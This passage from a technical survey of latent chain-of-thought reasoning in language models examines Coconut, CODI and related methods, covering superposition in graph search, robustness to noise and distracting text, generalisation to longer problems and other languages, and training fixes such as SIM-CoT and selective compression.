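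A fair measure of internal robustness would therefore compare the damage from noise with the damage from removing the vectors altogether. If $A_{\text{clean}}$, $A_{\text{noise}}$ and $A_{\text{removed}}$ are a model's accuracies with its normal vectors, with noisy ones and with none, the share of the vectors' contribution that survives the noise is

$$\frac{A_{\text{noise}} - A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{removed}}}$$

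In the strong-noise test by Cui and colleagues, CODI with a Llama backbone scored 27.5% on GSM8K, about half its accuracy without noise. It scored roughly 30% with no vectors, so the noise had removed all of the vectors' contribution to accuracy.

For LVR on V*, the formula has zero in the denominator because removing the vectors changes nothing, so the test can't measure the robustness of the latent reasoning, however stable the answers are. If noisy vectors mislead the model instead of merely not helping it, accuracy can also fall below the level without vectors, as it did slightly for CODI.

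Training a model to use its vectors may make it look less robust. Cui and colleagues retrained a Coconut model to use its vectors on ProsQA, and the retrained model lost nearly all of its accuracy under noise that the original had withstood. If the two were compared only by how much accuracy they kept, the original would seem far better, even though it ignored its latent reasoning.

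## Whether vectors avoid early mistakes by keeping several paths open

Compression might also help a model avoid early mistakes. When a model writes out its reasoning, it commits to one step at a time and may not recover from a wrong one. A latent vector can give some weight to several possible next steps at once, which researchers call superposition, so the model can delay choosing until it has more information. The main evidence comes from ProsQA, the logic puzzles on which Coconut scored 97.0% and a written chain scored 77.5%.

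### A wrong turn in a logic puzzle

Each ProsQA puzzle lists facts about invented categories, such as "Every terpus is a brimpus", and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. The facts form a graph in which people and categories are nodes and each fact is a one-way edge. On average, a puzzle has 36 edges and the shortest route to the answer uses 3.8 of them, so most of the facts aren't needed to answer the question.

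Hao and colleagues traced Coconut's reasoning on a puzzle about Alex, who is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. They stopped the latent reasoning after one or two vectors, made the model continue in words, and recorded the probability of each category it might write first. After one vector, "lempus" was the most likely, at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", at 0.87. The route to rorpus runs through grimpus, so the model had switched away from lempus. It found the right path when it started writing after two vectors, but after only one it ended at a category the question hadn't asked about. The model that wrote out its reasoning reached a dead end and then made up a rule that wasn't in the puzzle, "Every yumpus is a rempus".

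Delaying the choice of a path helps because the first choice is the hardest. Hao and colleagues found that the model's probabilities distinguished right categories from wrong ones more clearly near the ends of the graph, where less remains to explore.

Over the whole test set, invented edges and wrong destinations became rarer as vectors replaced more of the written steps. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, because an invented edge counts only if the model writes it down, and a model with more vectors writes fewer edges. The rise in accuracy is better evidence, but the versions with few vectors may have done badly because later training had overwritten their ability to write out steps, as Cui and colleagues found.

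The written-chain model also had little chance to learn to recover from mistakes. The training solutions go straight to the answer and include no examples of backtracking. The model scored only 0.8 points more than one that answered immediately. Models trained to reason at length do sometimes reconsider, as o1 did after 22 examples with the answer 42.

The Alex example doesn't prove superposition either. Any language model assigns probabilities to many words before it picks one. Coconut can also read the question again at each step, so it could have found rorpus at the second step without using any trace of grimpus in the first vector.

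### Searching a graph with one vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a vector can carry many paths at once. They give a recipe for a two-layer model that finds which of two nodes is reachable from a starting node. Its latent vector after $c$ steps is

$$h_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

where $V_c$ is the set of nodes reachable within $c$ steps and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$. For Alex, the first vector would contain Alex and all four categories, each with a weight of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. It wouldn't matter which category looked most promising.

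The first layer copies the start and end of every edge to a marker beside that edge. In the second layer, the current vector attends to the edges that start at nodes it already contains and adds the nodes where those edges end. A filter then removes any node whose weight is below a threshold and gives the rest equal weights. After enough steps, the model checks which of the two candidate answers is in the vector.

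The filter removes small errors while keeping several paths open. It rounds every node to "in" or "out" without choosing among the nodes, and Zou and colleagues say latent reasoning lacks this kind of rounding. But the weights shrink as the set grows, from 0.45 for five nodes to 0.21 for 23, so the filter tolerates less noise in larger graphs.

The model needs at most about as many vectors as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. For written chains in models with a fixed number of layers, the best known method needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues haven't proved that vectors are better, because they leave open whether a shorter written chain would work. Their construction also needs vectors with at least one component per vocabulary entry, while GPT-2's vectors have 768 components for a vocabulary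 of tens of thousands of entries. They suggest that a real model could fit the embeddings into fewer components.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proves more generally that latent reasoning allows efficient parallel computation, whereas a written chain has to work sequentially. Written chains are better for approximate counting, such as estimating how many solutions a problem has, because the model can pick words at random and use them as random samples. Both results concern what a model can compute efficiently, not how well it handles an altered question.

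To see whether training produces this kind of search, Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer models from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps. Coconut was almost always right. The written-chain model and one that answered immediately both scored about 75%, and a 12-layer written-chain model scored 83%. The table shows the average attention Coconut's vectors gave to different edges. The "frontier" is the set of nodes the search has just reached. The reachable category includes frontier edges, and the frontier category includes edges on the solution path.

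| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at a node not yet reachable | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Starting at a reachable node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Starting at a frontier node | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the solution path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The model follows the recipe loosely. It mostly ignores edges it can't reach yet, but increasingly favors the solution path over the other open ones.

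### Why training on one path can produce several

Coconut's training data shows only one path per puzzle, so it isn't obvious why the model would keep others open. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified two-layer model in which one number, $\mu$, sets how strongly the vector follows edges out of the nodes it contains. A node reached by two of these edges gets twice the boost of a node reached by one. If the vector contains five nodes, the better connected node is $e^{\mu/\sqrt{5}}$ times as probable as the other, which is 1.6 times at $\mu = 1$ and 88 times at $\mu = 10$. A moderate $\mu$ therefore keeps both nodes open, but a large one nearly eliminates the less connected node.

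Training changes $\mu$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{n\sqrt{K}}\,\big(d_* - F(\mu)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $n$ the number of nodes in the graph and $K$ the number in the vector. The correct next node has $d_*$ edges leading into it from nodes in the vector, and $F(\mu)$ is the average of this count over all nodes, weighted by the model's probabilities. $F$ rises with $\mu$ as the model favours well-connected nodes. If some other node has more such edges than the correct one, $F$ reaches $d_*$ at a finite $\mu$, and the growth stops. If the correct node is the best connected, $\mu$ grows without limit.

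In a two-layer model that reached 96.2% accuracy, the attention gap between frontier edges and other edges rose and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. But this gap doesn't show whether the frontier nodes had similar weights. Superposition also may not require a limit on $\mu$. According to the theory, $\mu$ grows without limit if training rewards every reachable node equally. Yet *Reasoning by Superposition* used a closely related method, training a model on randomly chosen frontier nodes, and that model spread its weight much as ordinary Coconut did and was almost always right.

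### The exploration–execution theorem

Zou and colleagues argue that a model can't both keep its options open and calculate reliably. They define ideal exploration as giving equal probability to all $B$ valid next steps, and measure how far the model's distribution $p$ is from this uniform distribution $q$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the most likely step has probability $I$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \ge -\log B - \frac{1}{B}\left[\log I + (B-1)\log\frac{1-I}{B-1}\right]$$

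For Alex's four categories, the minimum divergence is 0.02 at $I = 0.33$, 0.25 at $I = 0.6$ and 2.9 at $I = 0.99$. A higher $I$ also guarantees a larger decision margin, so greater certainty protects a choice from noise but reduces exploration. (The formula above is the one that Zou and colleagues prove in their appendix. The version in their main text is too high in some cases. With ten options and $I = 0.2$, it gives 0.044, but the smallest possible divergence is 0.037.)

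The theorem is correct but shows little more than that a distribution concentrated on one option isn't uniform. A good search should become less uniform as it rules options out. By this measure, Coconut explored poorly when it gave "rorpus" a probability of 0.87, although that was the right choice. The theorem also applies to one step at a time, so a model could still spread probability over several options early on and concentrate it on one later.

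It also does not show that latent reasoning explores more than written reasoning. Zou and colleagues assume that written chains are nearly certain at each step, and offer a separate proof that Coconut's divergence stays below a fixed limit. That proof shows at most that no option gets nearly all the probability, which is not enough to limit the divergence. For example, a model that gave 60% to one option, 40% to another and nothing to the remaining two would meet this condition but have infinite divergence.

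### Whether the vectors deserve the credit

Models without vectors do about as well as Coconut on ProsQA. One training method, iCoT, gradually deletes the written solution, starting with its first tokens, until only the answer is left. Hao and colleagues report that a model trained this way scored 98.2%, slightly more than Coconut. Coconut's curriculum also worked nearly as well without vectors, or with pause tokens in their place.

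These models don't write out a path either, so they can't commit to a wrong one in words, but they may still compare several paths inside the network. GPT-2 has 12 layers, which could be enough to search such a small graph in a single pass. In that case, postponing the choice is useful, but the model can do it without having vectors fed back in. This would also explain why Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut models gave almost the same answers on ProsQA before producing any vectors as they did afterward.

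The two-layer models can search far less in one pass, so they are better evidence that the search depends on the vectors. But Zhu and colleagues compared them only with models that write out their reasoning or answer immediately. Training a two-layer model with iCoT would show whether such models need the vectors or only the curriculum.

### Mixtures that collapse

Most robustness tests use pretrained backbones, which seem bad at holding several options in one vector. Backour (2026) tested this in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* by mixing the embeddings of ordinary words. One mixture was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and was inserted as a single vector into a question about its colour. A model that preserved the mixture would give red a 50% probability, and green and blue 25% each. Averaged over several such mixtures and wordings, the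 colour of the largest component got a 99.5% probability.

Backour also scored how well a model's layers preserved mixtures of two words, from 1 for perfect preservation to 0 for treating the mixture as whichever word has the larger share. The Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 0.63, and the one with 27 billion scored 0.13. Untrained copies with random weights scored 0.82 and 0.61, respectively, so training causes much of the collapse toward a single word. The collapse is also worse in larger models. Gemma 4 models followed the same pattern.

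Even if every layer preserved the mixture, repeatedly turning it into probabilities and feeding it back could destroy it. Suppose the mixture gives weight $w$ to one option and $1-w$ to the other, and let $u = 2w - 1$, so that $u$ is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when only one option is left. If the model has no overall preference between the options, then

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right)$$

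where $L$ measures how differently the model would continue from each option. Above $L = 2$, the leading option takes over. With $L = 4$, a 55–45 split becomes 82–18 after three steps and 97–3 after five. Below 2, every mixture drifts towards an even split and the model loses track of which option was ahead. Backour measured $L$ in two pretrained models over 50 steps and found that it was mostly above 2.

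With $L = 4$, a small disturbance roughly doubles at each step when the options are nearly tied, but shrinks to about a sixth once one option dominates. The mixture's robustness therefore depends on how close the options are, much as it does for a choice between words.

Coconut and CODI may avoid some of this because they feed back hidden states without converting them to probabilities between steps, and their training gives them a chance to learn how to use the vectors. A search also doesn't need to preserve every option perfectly, since it has to discard bad ones eventually. But Backour cites a study by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues that found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch. In fine-tuned models, the mixtures collapsed or went unused. Zhu and colleagues trained their two-layer models from scratch, whereas the Coconut and CODI models in the robustness tests were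 fine-tuned from pretrained ones.

### Wrong turns and altered questions

Recovering from a wrong first step is different from withstanding an altered question. In the Alex puzzle, the question was accurate, but the model couldn't yet tell where each path led. Further steps supplied that information. When someone adds a misleading sentence to the question, it stays there and can influence every step.

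Superposition could still help when the added fact is irrelevant. If Alex were given a fifth category that leads nowhere, the recipe of Zhu and colleagues would add it to the vector, but this couldn't remove the correct answer or make the wrong one reachable. The model would still be right after any number of such additions, as long as the weights stayed above the filter's threshold. A model that writes out its reasoning could follow the new category to a dead end.

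This is the clearest theoretical case for compression improving input robustness, but it applies to a hand-built model. ProsQA doesn't test whether trained models gain this robustness, because its training puzzles contain the same kinds of distractions as its test puzzles. A better test would add dead ends to the test puzzles alone, and compare Coconut with a written-chain model and an iCoT model built on the same backbone. If Coconut and iCoT were equally robust, the vectors would not explain the robustness. Chen and colleagues tested misleading text only on arithmetic problems.

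Arithmetic offers fewer chances to notice a mistake. If a vector in the pen problem represents both 24 and 26, subtracting five gives 19 and 21, and neither result looks wrong. The model can rule out 26 only by working out 4 × 6 again. If someone adds "the answer is 42", a vector that keeps several options open may include 42, and the model then needs a reason to reject it.

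## Longer problems, unfamiliar questions and new languages

Unlike adding an irrelevant sentence, lengthening a problem increases the calculation it requires, which is a particular difficulty for a model with a fixed number of latent vectors. Suppose the pen problem is extended to eight steps, so that after removing five pens, someone shares out the rest, adds new boxes and so on. A written-chain model can write eight equations and take longer to answer. Coconut's arithmetic training allots two vectors to each step, so its six vectors cover three steps, and eight steps would need sixteen. The model has to fit more into each vector or skip some of the work. An operator could let it produce extra vectors, but it hasn't been trained to use them.

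Other distribution shifts, such as new wording, larger numbers or another language, may make a question unfamiliar without adding steps to the solution. A fixed number of vectors then limits the model less, and a model that doesn't have to write out its reasoning in an unfamiliar language might even have an advantage.

### Multiplying three matrices or four

*Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning*, an anonymous submission, tests the effect of length with MATMUL, a benchmark in which the model multiplies three or four 2 × 2 matrices of small integers. In the submission's four-matrix example, the written solution contains two intermediate matrices, eight numbers in all, and the final product appears only in the answer. Three matrices would need only one intermediate.

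Each model trained on 400,000 problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Distill is a control that matches a teacher's hidden state as CODI does but produces no latent vectors.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B: GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B: 3 matrices | Llama-3.2-1B: 4 matrices | GPT-2: 3 matrices | GPT-2: 4 matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 55.3 | 97.2 | 60.5 | 92.2 | 43.9 |
| Answer only | 27.6 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
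| Distill | 27.7 | 21.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Coconut | 45.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CODI | 52.4 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CODI scores within three points of the written chain of thought on GSM8K but 74 points below it on three matrices. The gap on GSM8K is small partly because a model can solve over a quarter of the problems without any reasoning.

The results are weaker evidence about length. No model trained on three matrices was tested on four, so the separate results for three and four show how well each method learns longer problems, not whether it can extend what it has learned. Longer problems also involve larger numbers. If the original entries lie between −9 and 9, an entry in the final product can reach 2,916 with three matrices and 52,488 with four. This seems to matter for the written chain, whose accuracy was 97.2% with three matrices, which require two products, and 60.5%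 with four, which require three. If each product were equally likely to be right, independently of the others, 97.2% on two products would imply 98.6% on each and about 96% on three, so the later products must have been harder.

CODI beat Distill, which has no vectors, by 25 points on GSM8K but by only 1.7 points on three matrices. It seems not to have learned to use its vectors for matrices, so its collapse doesn't show that they ran out of capacity. The same goes for the GPT-2 models, which had no accuracy to lose when the fourth matrix was added.

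The researchers also tested whether models benefit from seeing several valid solutions to one problem. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote two to five different solutions for each GSM8K-style training problem without seeing the correct answer, and the researchers kept 100,000 problems that it answered correctly. They trained on either one fixed solution per problem or one picked at random in each epoch. With Llama, varying the solutions raised the written chain's accuracy from 36.2% to 40.3%, while CODI's fell from 24.8% to 24.1% and Coconut's from 18.6% to 16.1%.

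The proposed explanation, that CODI's training averages the solutions, can't be complete. If the teacher's hidden state is $a$ after one solution and $b$ after another, and both occur equally often, the student minimises its squared distance from them at $(a+b)/2$, which may represent neither. But Distill has the same alignment loss as CODI, and on three matrices a second way of grouping the product raised Distill's accuracy from 21.8% to 27.7% while lowering CODI's from 23.5% to 18.9%. Coconut gained nothing even though it has no alignment loss.

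### How much a calculation has to remember

A more controlled experiment looked inside the vectors. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model on a calculation that updates one number at a time:

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

The question gives the multipliers $x_t$, and each result is the remainder after division by 50. On problems with two or three steps, Liang and Pan could read every intermediate result from the model's hidden states during the latent steps. On problems with four or more, they could usually recover only the last one or two results.

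Dropping the earlier results works when later steps depend little on them. If the modulus is 50 and $x_t = 10$, the next result depends only on the remainder of $s_{t-1}$ after division by 5, so fifty possible values shrink to five. Thirty of the fifty possible multipliers merge values in this way. If the modulus is a prime such as 53, only a multiplier of zero merges values, so the answer depends on nearly everything that came before. With prime moduli, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results became faint or disappeared. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a second task, in which they directly set how many steps merged values.

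The load on the vectors therefore depends on how much information from earlier steps the answer requires, as well as on the number of steps. By this account, matrix multiplication is hard because most matrices are invertible, and multiplying by an invertible matrix loses no information.

### Longer paths through a graph

On logic puzzles, latent reasoning handled extra steps better than written reasoning did. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, trained five versions of a small four-layer model from scratch on an extended form of ProsQA. The shortest path to the answer had three to six edges in training and seven to twelve in the test. One version wrote out the path, one answered immediately, one used six pause tokens and two used six latent vectors. One of the latent versions could look back at the question when answering, while the other had to answer from the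 vectors alone. Neither latent version was trained on worked solutions.

The written-chain version did well on short puzzles but had the lowest accuracy of the five on long ones. Both latent versions were nearly perfect on short puzzles and the most accurate on long ones, with the vectors-only version slightly ahead.

Shortcuts explain much of the difference. In the training puzzles, the correct answer tended to have fewer edges leading into it than the wrong one. Cheng and Zhang built pairs of puzzles that reversed this cue but kept the solution path, and the immediate-answer and pause-token versions became much less accurate. The written-chain version's first step depended largely on how many edges entered and left each option, and when that cue was misleading, both the first step and the final answer were less accurate. Neither change had much effect on the latent versions.

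To find out what the latent versions did instead, Cheng and Zhang changed two edges at a chosen distance from the start so that the other candidate became the right answer. They then moved a single vector from a run on the changed puzzle into a run on the original. In the vectors-only version, a change near the start could flip the answer from an early vector onward, but a distant change took effect only through later vectors, as it would if the search spread outward from the start. Since six vectors covered paths of up to twelve edges, each must have advanced the search by more than one edge on the longest paths. The vectors-only version also kept its accuracy with five or seven vectors instead of six, while the version that could reread the question did worse with five.

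However, the written-chain version, like that of Hao and colleagues, had no examples of backtracking to learn from. It also had to write longer chains than any in its training data, while the latent versions always produced six vectors. A version trained to write out its search, including dead ends, might have done much better. The models were also tiny and had no pretraining, unlike those in the attack studies.

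### CODI on other arithmetic tests

Shen and colleagues compared CODI with a matched written-chain model on three sets of problems that neither model had trained on. Chen and colleagues' robustness tests had no such matched model. Besides MultiArith, Shen and colleagues used SVAMP, which rewords simple problems to detect models that rely on familiar patterns, and GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K with much larger ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

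| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written chain | 44.1 | 41.8 | 9.8 | 90.7 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 43.7 | 42.9 | 9.9 | 92.8 |
| GPT-2, answer only | 19.1 | 16.4 | 4.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, written chain | 61.6 | 66.7 | 15.6 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CODI | 55.6 | 61.1 | 12.8 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, answer only | 30.9 | 44.1 | 7.1 | 70.9 |

With GPT-2, CODI scored slightly higher than the written chain on all three sets, by margins small enough to be chance. With Llama it scored lower on all three, but it had also been six points behind on GSM8K. Its score with Llama was 90% of the written chain's on GSM8K, 92% on SVAMP and 97% on MultiArith, so the relative gap was no wider on those two unfamiliar sets. On GSM-Hard its score fell to 82% of the written chain's. Coconut showed a similar pattern with GPT-2, with 77% of the written chain's score on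 GSM8K and between 81% and 91% on the other sets.

SVAMP is especially relevant because some of its problems contain irrelevant numbers. In one, Philip has 87 oranges in 93 groups and 290 bananas in 2 groups, but the question is only about the bananas. If compression made a model much worse at ignoring such numbers, CODI should have fallen further behind its matched control on SVAMP than on GSM8K, but it didn't with either backbone. This suggests that compression doesn't cause most of CODI's losses to irrelevant facts. The evidence isn't decisive because SVAMP also contains problems without distractions, and Shen and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately.

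They attribute CODI's results to less overfitting, since its vectors have no exact targets to memorise, and report that CODI was less accurate on its training problems. That lower accuracy could also mean that CODI learned less. The overfitting explanation should also hold for Llama, but there the written chain was more accurate than CODI on every set.

### Questions in five languages

*Is continuous CoT better suited for multi-lingual reasoning?* (Bashir, Shomali and colleagues, 2026) compares CODI with a matched written-chain model, both built on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The study used CommonsenseQA and GSM8K-style problems with solutions in full sentences. One pair of models was trained only on English and then given the same tests in German, French, Chinese and Urdu. The table shows their accuracy in per cent and the average length of the written chains in tokens.

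| Test language | GSM8K: CODI | GSM8K: written chain | GSM8K: chain length | CommonsenseQA: CODI | CommonsenseQA: written chain | CommonsenseQA: chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.1 | 55.0 | 155 | 71.4 | 63.2 | 206 |
| German | 31.8 | 36.1 | 172 | 58.5 | 38.4 | 455 |
| French | 32.4 | 38.2 | 162 | 57.7 | 46.0 | 329 |
| Chinese | 30.5 | 27.4 | 171 | 57.6 | 48.4 | 204 |
| Urdu | 9.6 | 5.4 | 512 | 32.6 | 21.9 | 512 |

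Bashir and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning depends less on language and helps most with languages that have little training data. Their main example is Urdu. When they trained models on only the other four languages, CODI scored 12.3% in Urdu on GSM8K and 36.0% on CommonsenseQA, while the written-chain model scored 6.8% and 23.0%. CODI's CommonsenseQA score was also higher than the 34.7% of a written-chain model trained on Urdu.

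The chain lengths cast doubt on the Urdu comparison. The maximum length in these experiments was 512 tokens, so an average of 512.0 means every written chain reached the limit. The model had apparently failed to stop, and many chains may have ended before giving an answer. Its 21.9% on CommonsenseQA is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. On GSM8K, it did worse than the Llama model without fine-tuning, which scored 7.7% in Urdu. CODI's 9.6% was only two points above that. Even after training that included Urdu, the written chains averaged 476 tokens on CommonsenseQA, so the 34.7% is also a doubtful baseline. The German results suggest the same problem. Adding German to the training data cut the average chain on CommonsenseQA from 455 tokens to 297 and raised accuracy from 38.4% to 49.7%.

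The Chinese results are better evidence that CODI has an advantage. On GSM8K, the Chinese chains were of ordinary length, yet the English-trained CODI kept 66% of its English accuracy, while the written-chain model kept only 50%. In German and French, both models kept between 66% and 70%. After both models had trained on 4,619 Urdu problems, CODI also scored higher on GSM8K in Urdu, with 35.0% against 30.9%. The written chains in Urdu averaged a normal 199 tokens. These gaps suggest a real benefit, though all the results come from one small model and one random seed.

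The vectors may not be responsible for this result. CODI only has to produce a number or a letter, so it can't go wrong while writing a long Urdu text. The same would be true of a model that answered immediately, but Bashir and colleagues didn't train one. That comparison would be most informative on CommonsenseQA, where Li and colleagues found that removing a vector usually changed few answers. Bashir and colleagues also leave to future work whether the vectors for an Urdu question resemble those for its English translation.

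The reported compression of 29 times on GSM8K and 50 times on CommonsenseQA is also partly due to the long chains. It compares CODI's six vectors with written chains averaging 176 and 299 tokens across the five languages, including the Urdu chains, which ran to nearly 500. Even in English, the models' chains were more than twice as long as the solutions they learned from, which average 49 and 85 tokens by Shen and colleagues' count. Six vectors would be about 8 and 14 times shorter than chains of that length.

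### More steps or a new surface

These results may mean that compression still works when a question's surface form changes, but not when the question needs more steps. The gap between CODI and matched written-chain models stayed roughly the same on SVAMP, MultiArith and most of the language tests. CODI failed on matrices, and its vectors stopped showing every intermediate result once a calculation reached four steps.

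Several results don't fit this pattern. Cheng and Zhang's latent models handled twice as many steps as in training, and did better than a written chain. CODI on Llama lost more ground on GSM-Hard, which changes only the numbers in a problem, than on the other sets. In Liang and Pan's experiment, changing the modulus disrupted the latent reasoning even though no steps were added.

The amount of information that must pass between steps explains these cases better than the number of steps does. Larger numbers have more digits to carry forward, and a prime modulus requires the model to keep earlier results. In a graph search, many paths can lead to the same node, so the model only needs to record which nodes it has reached. However, this explanation was fitted to the results afterward, and it does not account for why irrelevant facts harm latent models. Testing it would require training a CODI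 model and a matched written-chain model on short problems, then evaluating both while varying the number of steps, the size of the numbers and the wording one at a time.

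## Training methods and hybrid designs meant to restore robustness

Most proposals for making latent reasoning more reliable change what the vectors contain or how much of the reasoning the model still writes out. Their designers often call the results robust, but usually mean that accuracy holds up across model sizes or on unfamiliar problem sets. Very few designers have tested their models on questions with misleading text.

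### Supervising every step

Adding vectors should give a latent model more chances to correct a mistake, but it can also ruin the training. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, trained Coconut with increasing numbers of latent steps. Accuracy generally rose up to the fourth step, then fell to 12.5% at the fifth. In their tests, a GPT-2 model that answered immediately scored 19.1%. (At Coconut's usual two vectors per step, that would be ten vectors.)

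In the failed run, the vectors became nearly identical to one another and drifted away from the embeddings of ordinary words. They mostly represented numbers and had almost lost the operators. A vector that holds 4 and 6 but no multiplication sign can't show whether the next number should be 24 or 10.

Wei and colleagues blame the lack of a target for each step. Their remedy adds a second network during training, with the same architecture as the model, which receives one latent vector $z_k$ and has to write out step $k$ of the solution. Its loss is

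$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \log p_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,1}, \dots, y_{k,t-1})$$

where $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of step $k$ and $\phi$ stands for the decoder's parameters. The decoder doesn't see the question, so in the pen problem it can write "4 × 6 = 24" reliably only if the vector contains the whole equation. The gradient passes back through the vector into the main model. After training, Wei and colleagues discard the decoder, so the finished model takes no extra steps.

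With GPT-2, adding the decoder raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.6% to 44.8%, compared with 42.7% for a written chain of thought, and the model used 12.2 tokens instead of 27.6. CODI gained only 0.6 points with GPT-2 and 3.4 with Llama-3.2-1B. With Llama-3.1-8B, CODI with the decoder reached 64.1%, which was 7.6 points below the written chain, but it beat the written chain by an average of 2.6 points on three unfamiliar sets of arithmetic problems. Training remained stable with 16 latent vectors.

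SIM-CoT remained easy to mislead despite the extra supervision from its decoder. In Chen and colleagues' white-box tests on a GPT-2 backbone, placing five optimised tokens before each question cut its GSM8K accuracy from 42.67% to 0.89%. PCCoT, which also runs on GPT-2 but has no such decoder, retained about the same share of its accuracy under this attack and was more robust to ordinary irrelevant facts on all three test sets. Chen and colleagues did not test a direct control, which would be the same GPT-2 model trained without the decoder.

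SIM-CoT's decoder trains the vectors to encode the correct steps of an unaltered problem, which doesn't train the model to ignore irrelevant numbers. A vector could clearly encode "467 × 8" even when that is the wrong step. But SIM-CoT could help show whether more latent steps make a model harder to mislead, because it can train with different numbers of vectors without collapsing. Nobody seems to have compared, for example, its 6-vector and 16-vector versions on questions with irrelevant facts.

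### Keeping the vectors distinct

Latent vectors can also lose their content by becoming the same for every question. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, plotted the vectors that Llama-3.1-8B produced for 20 questions. After two latent steps, Coconut's vectors for different questions had nearly merged.

They attribute this to feeding an output of the model back in as an input. The mismatch is worse in the eight-billion-parameter Llama, which has separate matrices for input embeddings and output scores, than in the smaller versions, which use one matrix for both. Their method blends the hidden state $h$ with an average of word embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities for the next token:

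$$e_{\text{pred}} = \sum_{w} \hat{P}(w)\,E(w), \qquad z = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $E(w)$ is the embedding of token $w$, and $\hat{P}$ is the probability distribution after the method removes unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. In the pen problem, if only "24" (90%) and "26" (6%) remain, $e_{\text{pred}}$ is about 94% the embedding of "24" and 6% that of "26".

Blending is certain to bring the input closer to the region the model knows. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all weighted averages of word embeddings, then

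$$\text{dist}(z, \mathcal{M}) \le \alpha\,\text{dist}(h, \mathcal{M})$$

To see why, let $m$ be the point in $\mathcal{M}$ nearest to $h$. Blending $m$ and $e_{\text{pred}}$ in the same proportions gives a point in $\mathcal{M}$ whose distance from $z$ is $\alpha$ times the distance from $h$ to $m$.

Blending might also filter some noise, although Liu and colleagues did not test this. If noise $\varepsilon$ shifts the hidden state but hardly changes the word probabilities, the next input moves by about $\alpha\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. This would partially reproduce the rounding that happens when the model chooses a word.

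On four sets of arithmetic problems, the eight-billion-parameter model averaged 68.8%, compared with 61.7% for a written chain and 41.5% for Coconut. Without the blending, it averaged 45.3%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the vectors with pause tokens, it averaged 61.6%, so badly constructed vectors were worse than tokens with no content. However, the method adds steps rather than compressing the reasoning, because the model still writes out a chain and inserts vectors where it is unsure of the next token.

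Having vectors that differ more from question to question doesn't seem to protect a model from misleading text. Among the text models that Chen and colleagues tested on GSM8K, CODI's vectors differed most and Render-of-Thought's least, yet Render-of-Thought retained the most accuracy with optimised prefixes and CODI came second. Distinct vectors clearly aren't enough, though the five models differ in too many other ways to rule out a benefit.

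### Compressing only part of the chain

If choosing a word removes small errors, a model could write out the parts where small errors matter and compress the rest. Xie and colleagues' Selective Latent Thinking (SLT) takes roughly this approach. A small decoder drafts up to five of the next tokens, and a gate scores how reliable each one is. The model compresses the longest run of tokens that all score above a threshold into a single vector. If the first token scores too low, the main model writes the next token itself. A final phase of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, with a larger reward for shorter chains.

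In the pen problem, the model might compress "so the boxes hold" but write out "24", which would discard any slight leaning towards 26. The compressed parts may get some of the same protection, since the vector comes from drafted tokens rather than directly from the main model's hidden state.

The table shows accuracy (%) on GSM8K and GSM-Hard, followed by average accuracy and average reasoning length across four datasets, which are those two plus SVAMP and MultiArith.

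| Backbone | Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Average accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written chain, full sentences | 53.5 | 13.4 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SLT, full sentences | 46.5 | 11.5 | 54.1 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written chain, bare equations | 52.8 | 13.0 | 57.0 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | SLT, bare equations | 47.2 | 10.8 | 54.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Written chain, full sentences | 82.2 | 50.2 | 79.2 | 70.1 |
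| Qwen3-4B | TokenSkip (shortened written chain) | 74.3 | 39.2 | 73.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | SLT, full sentences | 75.3 | 35.1 | 72.7 | 33.2 |

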